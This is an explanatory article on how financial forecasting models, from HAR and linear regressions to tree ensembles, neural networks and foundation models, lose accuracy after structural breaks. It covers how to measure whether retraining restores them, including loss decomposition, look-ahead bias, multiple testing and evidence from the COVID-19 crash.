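# Financial forecasting models after structural breaks: how they degrade and whether retraining restores them

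## What the models forecast and what a structural break is

A financial forecasting model is a rule that uses the data available today to predict a later value, such as next month's return on a stock. A computer chooses the rule's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) so that its outputs come as close as possible to what happened in past data, and forecasters then use the same parameters to predict the future. This works only while the relations in the past data continue to hold. Many of them changed within weeks during the financial crisis of 2008, and again when the COVID-19 pandemic hit markets in March 2020. A structural break is a lasting and usually abrupt change in the process that generates the data. The standard remedy is retraining, which means fitting the parameters again on data that include newer observations. How much accuracy this restores depends on what has changed.

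### Targets and inputs

A return is the percentage change in an asset's price over a day, a month or a year, including dividends. Researchers usually subtract the interest on a safe asset such as Treasury bills and forecast the remainder, called the excess return. Some models forecast only whether the price will rise or fall. Others forecast volatility, which is the size of price movements regardless of direction, or an economic series such as inflation.

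The models' inputs vary widely. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) forecasts the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 US stocks from 94 stock characteristics, such as size, recent price trend and ease of trading, combined with eight economy-wide series, such as the Treasury bill rate. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) uses only past daily returns, from 5 to 512 trading days. Volatility models mostly use past volatility, sometimes with the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply. The Phillips curve, a classic inflation model, uses unemployment.

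Returns are far harder to forecast than volatility because traders act on forecasts of returns. If a reliable model predicts that a stock will rise 2% tomorrow, people who know this buy today, which raises the price today and removes tomorrow's gain. Most of the price changes that remain are reactions to news that nobody had yet. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) quotes the economist Allan Timmermann, who calls return predictability a "moving target" because other forecasters copy a successful method and their trades remove the pattern. These trades are therefore one cause of the structural breaks that make returns hard to forecast.

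Volatility differs in that turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, so yesterday's volatility helps predict tomorrow's. Traders also can't tell from a forecast of turbulence whether to buy or sell the stock. They can use options to bet on the turbulence, but that mainly changes option prices and has much less effect on the size of tomorrow's swings.

### The model families

Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. The coefficients are easy to estimate when there are few inputs, but with hundreds the forecaster needs regularisation, such as a penalty on large coefficients, to stop the model from fitting noise.

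The heterogeneous autoregressive model, or HAR, is a linear regression that forecasts tomorrow's volatility from the past day, week and month. Audrino and Chassot (2024), in *HARd to Beat*, write it for a single stock as

$$RV_{t+1} = c + \beta_d\,RV_t^{(d)} + \beta_w\,RV_t^{(w)} + \beta_m\,RV_t^{(m)} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $RV_t^{(d)}$ is the logarithm of the sum of squared five-minute returns on day $t$, $RV_t^{(w)}$ and $RV_t^{(m)}$ are its averages over the last 5 and 22 trading days, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the model cannot forecast. The model has only four parameters to estimate. With illustrative values of $\beta_d = 0.4$, $\beta_w = 0.3$ and $\beta_m = 0.2$, a jump of 1 in today's value raises tomorrow's forecast by 0.4 + 0.3/5 + 0.2/22, or about 0.47. If the jump persists for a month, the forecast ends up 0.9 higher. So a HAR model responds to a crisis through its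 inputs even when its parameters stay fixed, and retraining has to improve on that response.

Tree ensembles combine many decision trees. Each tree sorts observations into groups using yes-or-no questions about the inputs, then forecasts from the past outcomes in each group. A random forest averages trees grown on random resamples of the data. Boosting, of which CatBoost is a common version, adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

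Neural networks pass inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and with enough of these they can approximate almost any relation. They usually have many parameters. Adding layers does not always improve accuracy, which peaked at three hidden layers in Gu and colleagues' monthly stock forecasts.

Time series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, are large neural networks pretrained on large collections of time series, many from outside finance. A user can apply one unchanged ("zero-shot") or fine-tune it by training it further on their own data.

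### Out-of-sample R²

The usual score for return forecasts compares a model's squared errors with those of a very simple forecast:

$$R^2_{OOS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - b_t)^2}$$

In this formula, $y_t$ is the outcome, $\hat{y}_t$ is the model's forecast, and $b_t$ is the benchmark forecast. "Out-of-sample" means that the sums cover only data not used to fit the model. A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the benchmark scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

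Two R² values are comparable only if they are measured against the same benchmark. For the market as a whole, researchers often use the average of past returns as the benchmark. For individual stocks, Gu and colleagues use a forecast of zero, because a single stock's past average is so noisy that it is too easy to beat. The same forecasts from their three-input linear regression have an R² of 0.16% against zero and 3.74% against the historical average.

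R² values near zero are normal for return forecasts. If a stock's monthly excess return averages zero with a standard deviation of 10%, and the forecastable part has a standard deviation of 0.6%, the variances are 100 and 0.36. Even a model that captures the forecastable part exactly then has an R² of only 0.36%. A model whose forecasts are unrelated to returns and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2% has an average squared error of 100 + 4 = 104, so its R² is −4%.

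Actual results are close to these two cases. Gu and colleagues obtained 0.33% to 0.40% from tree ensembles and neural networks, and −3.46% from a plain linear regression on all 920 inputs. At the daily horizon, CatBoost, a strong benchmark in the tests by Rahimikia and colleagues, scored between −0.25% and −0.03% on US stocks and predicted the direction correctly about 51% of the time.

Forecasts with such scores can still be profitable. In a test by Gu and colleagues, an investor who used neural network forecasts to move in and out of the S&P 500 would have earned a Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) of 0.77, against 0.51 for holding the index. Trading costs can erase such gains. A daily trading strategy based on the CatBoost forecasts, which had a negative R², returned over 40% a year before costs, but every strategy that Rahimikia and colleagues tested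 with costs of 0.4% had a negative Sharpe ratio.

Breaks are hard to recognise when the signal is this weak. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, showed that a variable is quite likely to forecast badly for an extended period even when it does predict returns and its coefficient never changes, so a poor year is weak evidence of a break. But many predictors do seem to fail for good. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested 29 proposed predictors of the US stock market's excess return. More than a third no longer had a statistically significant relation to returns even in the data used for fitting, and half of the others did poorly out of sample. Among the standard predictors in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), only the ratio of dividends to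 prices beat the historical average. Some of these relations may have broken, while others were probably flukes from the start, which happens when many researchers search the same data.

### Fitting, retraining and training windows

Suppose a forecaster fits a model at the end of 2018 on data from 2014 to 2018 and uses it throughout 2019. At the end of 2019 and of each year after that, the forecaster can leave the parameters unchanged (a frozen model), retrain on the most recent five years (a rolling window), or retrain on all the data since 2014 (an expanding window).

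| Year to forecast | Frozen model | Rolling window | Expanding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2014–2018 | 2014–2018 | 2014–2018 |
| 2020 | 2014–2018 | 2015–2019 | 2014–2019 |
| 2021 | 2014–2018 | 2016–2020 | 2014–2020 |

If a break occurs at the start of March 2020, all three models forecast the rest of that year without any post-break training data, so retraining on this yearly schedule cannot help until the 2021 forecasts. For 2021, the rolling window contains 10 post-break months out of 60 and the expanding window 10 out of 84, so most of the training data still come from before the break. A shorter window would raise the share of new data but leave fewer observations for estimating the parameters.

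A walk-forward test repeatedly fits a model on past data and forecasts the next period. Gu and colleagues ran one with forecasts from 1987 to 2016, refitting each year on an expanding window. The natural control is a frozen model, which the researcher estimates once and uses for the whole test period. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Ensemble Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) calls this the "fixed scheme".

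### Regimes, breaks and gradual drift

A regime is a period in which the relations a model relies on stay roughly constant. The statistical idea goes back to *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (1989), in which Hamilton treated the parameters of a forecasting equation as the outcome of a hidden process that jumps between a few states. His method estimates the probability of each state at each date from the data. Hamilton applied it to postwar US output and found recurring shifts between positive and negative growth that could be used to define recessions.

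Hamilton's regimes recur, but after many structural breaks the market does not return to an earlier regime. Suárez-Cetrulo, Quintana and Cervantes (2023), in *Machine Learning for Financial Prediction Under Regime Change Using Technical Analysis*, likewise distinguish a market that returns to an earlier price process from one that moves to a new process. Retraining a model on data from an earlier crisis is useful if the next crisis is similar, but may make its forecasts worse if it is not.

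Gradual drift is a change that spreads over many periods. Computer scientists sometimes divide it further. *CaDrift* (2026), for example, distinguishes "incremental" drift, in which the process changes slightly at every step, from "gradual" drift, in which the old and new processes alternate until the new one takes over. A typical financial case is the slow decline in the returns to a known predictor as more investors learn of it. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this decline as one reason why old data mislead.

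### Four kinds of shift

A one-input model is enough to separate the changes that matter:

$$y_{t+1} = a + b\,x_t + e_{t+1}$$

The values of the input $x$ can change, and so can the coefficient $b$, the average level $a$ and the size of the noise $e$.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while their relation to the outcome stays the same. In the notation of *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026), $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ does not. In March 2020 the VIX closed above 80, about twice its highest close of 2014 to 2018. A model fitted on those five years would have had no example of such a value, even if the VIX's relation to the next day's volatility had stayed the same. A linear regression extends its line to the new value, which works well if the true relation is linear. A random forest cannot forecast anything above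 the highest outcome in its training data, because it averages past outcomes.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, and its simplest form in the equation above is a change in $b$. Rossi recounts that oil prices were an important predictor of stock prices in the 1970s but later lost that importance. A model that kept the old coefficient would give oil prices too much weight in its forecasts.

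A shift in the average level changes $a$. Strictly, it is also a change in $P(y \mid x)$, but it deserves separate treatment because it can be recognised by errors that keep the same sign. Both the Federal Reserve and the professional forecasters in Rossi's data underpredicted US inflation between 1970 and 1980, then overpredicted it for two decades.

A rise in noise makes $e$ larger but does not change the best forecast. The S&P 500 rose by 11.6% on 13 October 2008 and fell by 9.0% two days later. A return model could have forecast hardly any of either move, so its errors grew even if its parameters were still right. Retraining cannot remove this part of the error. What counts as noise depends on the target, however, since a volatility model is meant to forecast the size of such moves.

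Whether a change appears as a concept shift also depends on the model's inputs. Barboza and colleagues prove that when a hidden factor drives both the input and the outcome, a change in how often that factor occurs can alter the relation between the two, even though the mechanism that produces the outcome stays the same. In their medical example, a treatment may look less effective if patients become more severely ill. If the model is given a measure of severity, the apparent concept shift becomes a covariate shift. In forecasting, a change in a missing input can likewise look like a change in the relation between the model's inputs and the outcome.

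Real breaks combine these changes, which can offset each other. Rossi shows that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its accuracy. Suppose a model always forecasts zero, $a = 0$, and the input $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The model's expected squared error is the noise variance plus $b^2$. If $b$ goes from 0 to 2 while the noise variance falls from 100 to 96, the error stays at 100, but a refit that included $x$ could now reduce it to about 96.

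Anyone maintaining a forecasting model through a structural break needs to know how much the break reduced its accuracy, how much of that loss any update could recover, and which kind of update would recover it.

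## Measuring what a break costs a model

A model's average squared error can rise after a structural break because the market became noisier, because the model's parameters went out of date, or because the inputs no longer predict the outcome as well as they did. Retraining helps only with out-of-date parameters, so a forecaster has to work out how much of the increase came from each cause before judging whether retraining worked.

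### Splitting the loss

Suppose the outcome depends on a single input:

$$y_{t+1} = \beta x_t + e_{t+1}$$

The input $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The noise $e$ has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and is unrelated to $x$. A forecaster who uses the coefficient $b$ forecasts $b x_t$ and so makes an error of $(\beta - b)x_t + e_{t+1}$. Because $x$ and $e$ are unrelated, the average squared error is

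$$\sigma^2 + (\beta - b)^2$$

A forecast of zero is the case $b = 0$, with an average squared error of $\sigma^2 + \beta^2$. With zero as the benchmark, the out-of-sample R² is therefore

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2 + (\beta - b)^2}{\sigma^2 + \beta^2} = \frac{\beta^2 - (\beta - b)^2}{\sigma^2 + \beta^2}$$

A noisier market raises $\sigma^2$, an out-of-date coefficient raises $(\beta - b)^2$, and weaker predictability lowers $\beta^2$. All three reduce the R² of a model that had the right coefficient before the break.

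In the following example, the break changes $\beta$ from 0.2 to −0.1 and raises the noise variance from 1 to 4.

| | Model's error | Error of a zero forecast | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break, $b = 0.2$ | 1.00 | 1.04 | 3.8% |
| After the break, frozen model, $b = 0.2$ | 4.09 | 4.01 | −2.0% |
| After the break, best refit, $b = -0.1$ | 4.00 | 4.01 | 0.25% |

The frozen model's error rises by 3.09 after the break, and 3 of that is extra noise. The other 0.09 is the avoidable loss, the part of a frozen model's post-break error that the best refit of the same kind of model would remove. The avoidable loss is only about 2% of the frozen model's error, but removing it raises the R² by 2.2 percentage points, which is a lot for a return forecast.

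The R² fell by 5.8 points, and even a perfect refit would leave 3.6 of them unrecovered. The split of those 3.6 points between noise and weaker predictability depends on the order of the calculation. If the noise changes first, the best possible R² drops from 3.8% to 1.0%, and the smaller coefficient then lowers it to 0.25%. Reversing the order gives the same two drops with the causes swapped. The avoidable loss, the 2.2 points a perfect refit would recover, is the more useful number because it does not depend on this order.

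The avoidable loss from an out-of-date coefficient depends on the input's variance. If $x$ has variance $v$ instead of 1, the loss is $v(\beta - b)^2$. A covariate shift that quadrupled the input's variance after the break would have raised the avoidable loss to 0.36.

In practice, forecasters can't achieve the best refit because they have to estimate the new coefficient from a limited number of noisy observations. With $n$ post-break observations, the variance of the estimated coefficient is roughly $\sigma^2/n$, or $4/n$ here, and this estimation error adds to the forecast error. A model retrained only on post-break data beats the frozen model once $4/n$ is below 0.09, which takes about 45 observations, or less than four years of monthly data. It beats a forecast of zero once $4/n$ is below 0.01, which takes more than 400 observations, or over 33 years of monthly data.

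### Training fit is the wrong starting point

One way to measure the damage is to compare a model's errors after the break with its errors on the training data. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, built a statistical test on this comparison. They define a forecast breakdown as out-of-sample performance significantly worse than in-sample performance. For a linear regression, they split the expected gap into a change in noise, a change in parameters and overfitting, the last of which can produce a gap even without a break.

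Even without a break, overfitting creates a gap between a model's training error and its error on new data. The coefficients are chosen to fit the training data, including its noise, which lowers the training error and raises the error on new data. For a regression with $k$ coefficients and $m$ training observations, the gap is about $2\sigma^2 k/m$. With ten coefficients, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.2, more than twice the avoidable loss in the example. Giacomini and Rossi subtract an estimate of this term from their test statistic. A simpler precaution is to compare errors after the break with out-of-sample errors from before it.

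Extra noise doesn't change the best forecast, so even a genuine breakdown isn't necessarily a reason to change the model, as Giacomini and Rossi point out. It is a reason when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, or when the forecaster also reports a range around the forecast. In the example, a range that contained 95% of outcomes before the break would contain only about 67% afterwards. Refitting the noise variance would correct the range.

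### Models with more coefficients than observations

When a model has many inputs, how much out-of-date parameters worsen its forecasts depends on the changes in all the coefficients together. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, calculate this effect for linear models that can have more parameters than training observations. They use "posterior drift" to mean concept shift, which here is a change in the true coefficients between the training and test data.

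Let $c$ be the number of inputs divided by the number of training observations. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, none is missing and the forecaster uses no regularisation, the expected error beyond unavoidable noise in a large sample is

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\,\sigma^2 + \lVert \beta_{new} - \beta_{old} \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } c < 1$$

$$\frac{1}{c-1}\,\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{c}\lVert \beta_{new} - \beta_{old} \rVert^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)\lVert \beta_{new} \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } c > 1$$

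The squared double bars mean the sum of squares over all coefficients. The $\sigma^2$ terms are estimation error, and the term after them is the many-input version of the 0.09 in the example. At $c = 0.5$, estimation error is as large as the noise variance, so it can easily exceed the error that a break adds.

When there are more inputs than observations, many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and the formula assumes that the forecaster takes the smallest set. This divides the error from the shift by $c$, so at $c = 50$ only 2% of the squared change in coefficients counts towards the error. The shift adds less error only because the model captured little of the old relation. The model also misses 98% of the new relation, and the last term is the resulting error.

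The same paper derives the profit of an investor who takes a position equal to the forecast, selling short when it is negative. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the average profit is the sum of each old coefficient times its new value, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $c$ and on the regularisation. In the one-input example with a known coefficient, the factor is 1. The profit per period is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 before the break and 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02 after it, and the best refit raises it to 0.01. Noise makes this profit riskier but does not change its average. In Coqueret and Laguerre's calculations, a shift damages the Sharpe ratio most when the signal was already weak, as it usually is in returns.

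Their evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. They reran a strategy from *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, by Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), which turns 15 predictors of the US stock market into random nonlinear features. This version uses 600 of them and is refitted every month on only the last 12 months of data. With settings from the original study, the strategy earned an average of 7.24% a month in 2005–2019 but 0.52% in 1975–1989. Its positions are so large that its volatility exceeds 100% a year, which is more than an investor could tolerate.

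The model retrains every month, so the weak period is not due to a lack of retraining. The relation may have changed faster than a 12-month window could follow, returns may have been less predictable, or the difference may be partly luck. Coqueret and Laguerre try to isolate the effect of the shift by generating artificial returns from the fitted coefficients, and the strategy does much better on them. But these returns contain no noise term, so the improvement comes from removing both the noise and the shift, and it overstates how much breaks reduce performance.

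They also report several break dates in the relation between the market and its predictors, including December 1982 and January 2002. They found these dates by searching for sudden changes in coefficients estimated on 15-year rolling windows. Because neighbouring windows share all but one month of data, the estimates drift slowly even if the true coefficients are constant, so the exact dates deserve little weight.

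### Predictors that weaken after publication

In the worked example the coefficient changed sign, which left a weaker relation for a refit to find. Often a relation keeps its sign and simply shrinks. McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured how much this happens to published predictors in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*

McLean and Pontiff collected 97 stock characteristics from 80 studies that had reported a relation with later returns. For most of them, they formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns according to the original study and sells short the fifth with the lowest. The portfolios returned an average of 0.582% a month in the original study's sample, 0.402% between the end of that sample and publication, and 0.264% after publication. Relative to each predictor's own average in the original sample, returns were 26% lower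 in the second period and 58% lower in the third.

The 26% decline before publication is an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical fluke, because some investors probably traded on the findings before they were published. The further decline of 32 percentage points after publication is consistent with investors reading the research and weakening the pattern by trading on it. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected stocks, as did short selling of the stocks that the predictors identified as overpriced. Returns also stayed higher where the stocks were expensive or risky to trade. The drop is still 53% after removing effects common to all predictors in the same month, so a general decline over the years doesn't explain the result.

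These percentages suggest that retraining may have little predictability left to capture. Suppose a coefficient falls by 58% while the noise stays the same, and the model's R² used to be 1%. The frozen model now forecasts returns more than twice as large as it should, and its R² is about −0.16%. The best refit has an R² of about 0.18%, which is above zero but less than a fifth of the old level. More generally, a frozen one-input model becomes worse than a forecast of zero once the true coefficient falls by more than half.

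Retraining does not change the portfolio of an investor who only ranks stocks by one such predictor, because a smaller positive coefficient produces the same ranking. That portfolio now earns less. Retraining can still help a model with many predictors, because it can move weight from those that have weakened to those that have not. McLean and Pontiff reject the hypothesis that the returns disappear entirely, so there is usually some effect left to estimate.

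Part of the decline comes from flukes rather than a structural break. If chance inflated the original estimate, the true coefficient was small all along, and newer data correct the estimation error. Retraining improves a model in the same way after a real break, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that the market changed.

### The four-way comparison

To find out what retraining achieved, a researcher needs forecasts for the same dates from four sources: the frozen model, the same model retrained on schedule, a naive benchmark such as always forecasting zero, and a refit that uses hindsight. If the retrained model in the example uses 100 post-break observations, the expected results are roughly as follows.

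| Forecast | Average squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 4.09 | −2.0% |
| Retrained model | 4.04 | −0.75% |
| Naive benchmark (zero) | 4.01 | 0% |
| Hindsight refit | 4.00 | 0.25% |

Retraining removed 0.05 of the avoidable 0.09, or 56%, but the retrained model still did worse than the naive benchmark. Even perfect retraining, as measured by the hindsight refit, would barely have beaten that benchmark. A comparison of only the frozen and retrained models would make the retraining look like a success.

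The frozen and retrained models should differ only in their training dates. If the retrained version also gets new inputs or better regularisation, the measured gain from retraining will include the effect of those changes. The same neural network trained twice on the same data can give different forecasts, so the researcher should average over several training runs of each version.

The researcher also has to update any benchmark that uses past data, such as the historical average return, in date order. After a shift in the average return, that benchmark will be out of date for a while, which can make a poor model look good by comparison.

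Testing models on the same dates greatly reduces the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart. Squared errors vary enormously from date to date, mostly because of noise that affects every model alike, and subtracting one model's squared error from another's on the same date removes most of that noise. If $x$ and $e$ in the example are normally distributed, the avoidable loss of 0.09 is likely to stand out at two standard errors after about 720 forecasts. If the models were tested on different dates, even within the same regime, each would need about 32,000. Collecting 720 forecasts already takes 60 years if they are monthly and nearly three years if they are daily.

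An average over the whole test can hide the effect of a break. If a break adds 0.09 to the error for one year of a 20-year test, it raises the average error by only 0.0045. This is one reason Rossi recommends local measures of accuracy over full-period averages. Plotting the difference between the frozen and retrained models' errors over a moving window shows when retraining helped and for how long.

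The hindsight refit is the hardest of the four to get right. Fitting the model to the post-break period and scoring it on that same period understates the error, because the model overfits. With one coefficient and 100 observations, the expected error is 3.96 instead of 4.00, which raises the apparent avoidable loss by 0.04, to 0.13. A large neural network could fit the period almost perfectly, which would make nearly all of the frozen model's error look avoidable.

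A better method is to divide the post-break period into blocks, fit the model on all but one, and score it on the block left out, repeating this for each block. Some of the fits use data from after the dates they forecast, which is acceptable because the refit is only a benchmark. The benchmark now contains some estimation error, so on average it understates the avoidable loss. Reporting both versions gives a range. In their theory, Capponi and colleagues use a less demanding benchmark, the best choice from a fixed list of candidate models and training windows. This measures the loss from choosing badly from the list, but not the loss from having no post-break data.

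### Look-ahead

Only the hindsight refit may use data from after the forecast date. A test has look-ahead if any other forecast depends on information that did not exist on its forecast date. Look-ahead usually makes retraining look more effective than it was.

Some leaks of later information are easy to miss. Statistical agencies revise figures such as economic growth for years, so a model trained on today's version of the 2008 data has better information than anyone had in 2008. Researchers often rescale inputs by their average and standard deviation, and if they calculate these over the full sample, the model's inputs for 2007 already reflect the turbulence of 2008. Researchers also use later information if they start the training window in March 2020 because of the break, since forecasters at the time could not be sure of that date.

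Outcomes also arrive late. A model that forecasts returns over the next 12 months cannot train on a forecast made in March 2020 until March 2021, when the outcome is complete. If the test leaves out this delay, the retrained model gets post-break data a year too early.

Even a small leak of future data can change a study's conclusions about when stock market returns are predictable. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) reported that predictability comes in "pockets", or limited periods. They identified these periods with kernel regressions, which give more weight to observations close in time to the date of interest. Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) replicated the study in a paper with the same main title, *Pockets of Predictability*, and found that the original code gave weight to observations on both sides of each date and so used future data. After they corrected this, most of the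 original conclusions no longer held.

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, accepted the coding error but replied that it affected only the identification of pockets, not the return forecasts. They said their main conclusions hold if they smooth the forecasts before looking for pockets. That may be right, but they proposed the smoothing after the corrected version of their original method had failed, and on data they had already studied, so new data would be a stronger test. In a follow-up on the effects of research design, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) added that return predictability has declined in recent decades and that the possible gains are very sensitive to trading costs.

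Tuning can also introduce look-ahead, even if every fit uses only past data. Coqueret and Laguerre tested a random-feature strategy whose bandwidth setting controls how nonlinear the features are. With light regularisation, the strategy returned an average of 6.51% a month over the full sample when they used the bandwidth that had worked best in the previous 15-year period, and 13.12% when they chose the best bandwidth for each period in hindsight. In 1960–1974, it made 6.73% a month with hindsight and lost 6.78% a month without it. For the same reason, a researcher has to choose the retraining schedule and window length using only earlier data. Large pretrained forecasters can also introduce look-ahead, because their training data may include the test period.

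### Trying many schedules

A researcher can retrain daily, weekly, monthly or yearly, on windows of many lengths, and at different times after a break. If one of these combinations does well, it may only be the luckiest. Suppose 20 schedules are all exactly as good as never retraining, and their measured gains are independent. The best of the 20 will on average appear 1.9 standard errors better than never retraining, and there is a 64% chance that at least one passes a one-sided test at the 5% level. Real schedules share most of their data, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

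In *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns*, Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach (2024) fitted over a thousand stock forecasting models that differed in algorithm, target, inputs and training method. They varied seven design choices, including whether the training window was rolling or expanding, according to a summary by the investment research site CXO Advisory. The spread in portfolio returns from these choices was 59% larger than the ordinary standard error, which measures only the uncertainty from a limited sample. A published result based on one of many reasonable designs can therefore be much less certain than its margin of error suggests.

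A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing one schedule before the test, or by choosing it on an early period and reporting its results on a later one. Otherwise, the researcher should report the results of every schedule tried, since a gain that appears across most of them is unlikely to come from picking the best.

### Three or four crises

A long test can contain thousands of forecasts but very few breaks. The main test by Capponi and colleagues covers almost 27 years of US data but includes only three recessions. If retraining made no difference on average and each crisis were a coin toss, retraining would win three out of three crises 12.5% of the time and four out of four 6.25% of the time. So even a perfect record over four crises would not meet the usual 5% significance threshold.

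Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, examines this scarcity with a model of two regimes, calm and crisis. Let $\pi$ be the share of crisis days in the training data and $q$ the share in the period when the forecaster uses the model. If the model's error rate within each regime stays the same, the overall error rate changes by

$$(q - \pi)\,(R_{crisis} - R_{calm})$$

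where $R$ is the error rate in each regime. Suppose a model predicts the direction of the market wrongly on 48% of calm days and 53% of crisis days. If crisis days go from 10% of the training data to 30% of the period of use, its error rate rises by 0.2 × 5, or one percentage point. No parameter has gone out of date in this case. The model has simply met more of the days on which it was always worse.

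Using ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, Poudel trained five kinds of model on eight years of data and tested them on the next two. A measure based on the actual share of crisis days in the test period correlated at 0.73 with the size of the change in error. A version that used only training data correlated at 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. Poudel concludes that crises are easy to recognise in hindsight, but that training windows contain too few of them to show when the next will come.

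Neither correlation is strong evidence for this. The first is high partly because the formula for the change in error contains the same difference in crisis shares as the measure. The second comes from a poor forecast, which uses the probability of entering a crisis on the next day in place of the share of crisis days over the next two years. A better forecast might do better, but that would be hard to show with so few crises.

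The scarcity itself is easier to demonstrate. Poudel uses a standard method that cuts a series into blocks long enough to be almost independent of each other and counts the blocks instead of the days. The block length is

$$\frac{\ln(nC)}{g}$$

where $n$ is the number of days, $g$ is the daily probability of entering a crisis plus the daily probability of leaving one, and $C$ is 1 divided by the share of time spent in the rarer regime. If calm periods last 200 trading days on average and crises last 50, then $g$ is 0.005 + 0.02 = 0.025 and $C$ is 5. Eight years of daily data, or 2,016 days, give blocks of 369 days, so the window contains only five of them. The method is deliberately cautious, but it shows why daily data do not provide thousands of independent lessons about crises.

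Adding more markets to a test adds less evidence when those markets move together. Poudel treats 84 test windows as independent, but they come from ten indices with at most nine test periods each, and most of the world's stock markets fell together in 2008 and again in 2020. If retraining helps on all ten indices in both crises, the evidence is much closer to two independent observations than to twenty.

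## What happened to learned forecasters in crises

The COVID-19 crash exposed neural networks to conditions their designers had not planned for. Studies published from 2021 to 2023 followed networks through the crash in four tasks: forecasting volatility, hedging options, trading on price trends and forecasting company earnings. None compared the original network with a retrained copy, so they do not show how much retraining would have helped. Comparing the network with a simpler method on the same dates partly fills this gap. If a rule with no fitted parameters got worse by as much as the network, out-of-date parameters probably explain little of the network's decline.

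### Volatility and option hedging in March 2020

In *DeepVol*, Moreno-Pino and Zohren (2022) forecast a stock's daily volatility with a neural network whose only input is the stock's five-minute returns from the day before. They trained it on half of the NASDAQ-100 stocks, using data from October to December 2019, a period with no crash, and chose its settings using January 2020. They then tested it on the other half from February 2020 to September 2021, and describe no refit in those 20 months.

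For comparison, the researchers fitted the network on a year of data ending in September 2020 and tested it on January to September 2021. The table shows both tests' root mean squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. HEAVY is a classical model that updates its volatility estimate each day using intraday data.

| Forecast | 2021 test | Pandemic test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVol | 8.5 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
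| HAR | 10.3 | 25.0 | 2.4 |
| HEAVY | 10.2 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Tomorrow equals today | 11.4 | 35.2 | 3.1 |

DeepVol's error nearly tripled, but so did the error of a forecast that repeats today's volatility. That forecast has no parameters that could go out of date, so most of the increase reflects the size of the price swings. A few extreme days account for much of the increase. DeepVol's largest error was 275 in the pandemic test and 72 in 2021, while its median error was slightly lower in the pandemic test.

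DeepVol's lead over HAR shrank from 18% to 7% in the pandemic. The crisis may have caused this, but the pandemic version was also fitted on three months of data instead of twelve, and it forecast stocks that were not in those data.

Moreno-Pino and Zohren found that the classical models were slow to follow the jumps. In their plots of four stocks, every model reacted to the first crash, but HEAVY and another classical model hardly moved during the smaller shocks later in 2020. These models smooth over a longer history, whereas DeepVol uses a single day. However, DeepVol did not win on every measure. HEAVY and HAR both beat it in the pandemic test on the loss it was trained to minimise, which penalises forecasts that are too low more than those that are too high.

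Dealers who have sold options buy the underlying index, and sometimes other options, so that gains on one side offset losses on the other. To choose the amounts, they need to forecast how these prices will move together. Cohen, Reisinger and Wang (2022), in *Hedging option books using neural-SDE market models*, modelled the index and two factors that summarise option prices using equations with random terms, in which neural networks set the typical direction and size of the movements. They trained the model on European index options from 2002 to 2018, tested it on data from January 2019 to September 2021, and do not describe refitting it.

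The researchers measured hedging error as the variation in the hedged portfolio's value, as a percentage of the variation without a hedge. The errors of all the methods that also used an option as a hedge rose sharply in March 2020 and stayed unusually high until the winter. One of these methods used the Heston model, a standard option pricing model with a handful of parameters, and its error jumped even though the researchers recalibrated the model every day.

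When the researchers hedged with only the index and adjusted the hedge daily, the frozen neural model had an error of 18.4% over the whole test, against 19.8% for the Heston model, which had fresh parameters. The models also differ in form, so this doesn't show that refitting is useless, but the neural model's old parameters evidently didn't hurt it severely.

After the outbreak, one version of the neural hedge did fall behind a simpler one when both were adjusted weekly. The first version used an option as well as the index, and corrected its positions for the correlation that the network had learned between the two factors. The simpler version ignored that correlation. When both used seven-month options, the error with weekly adjustment over the whole test was 6.1% for the first version and 4.1% for the simpler one. With daily adjustment, the first version remained the best of the four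 hedges that the researchers followed over time.

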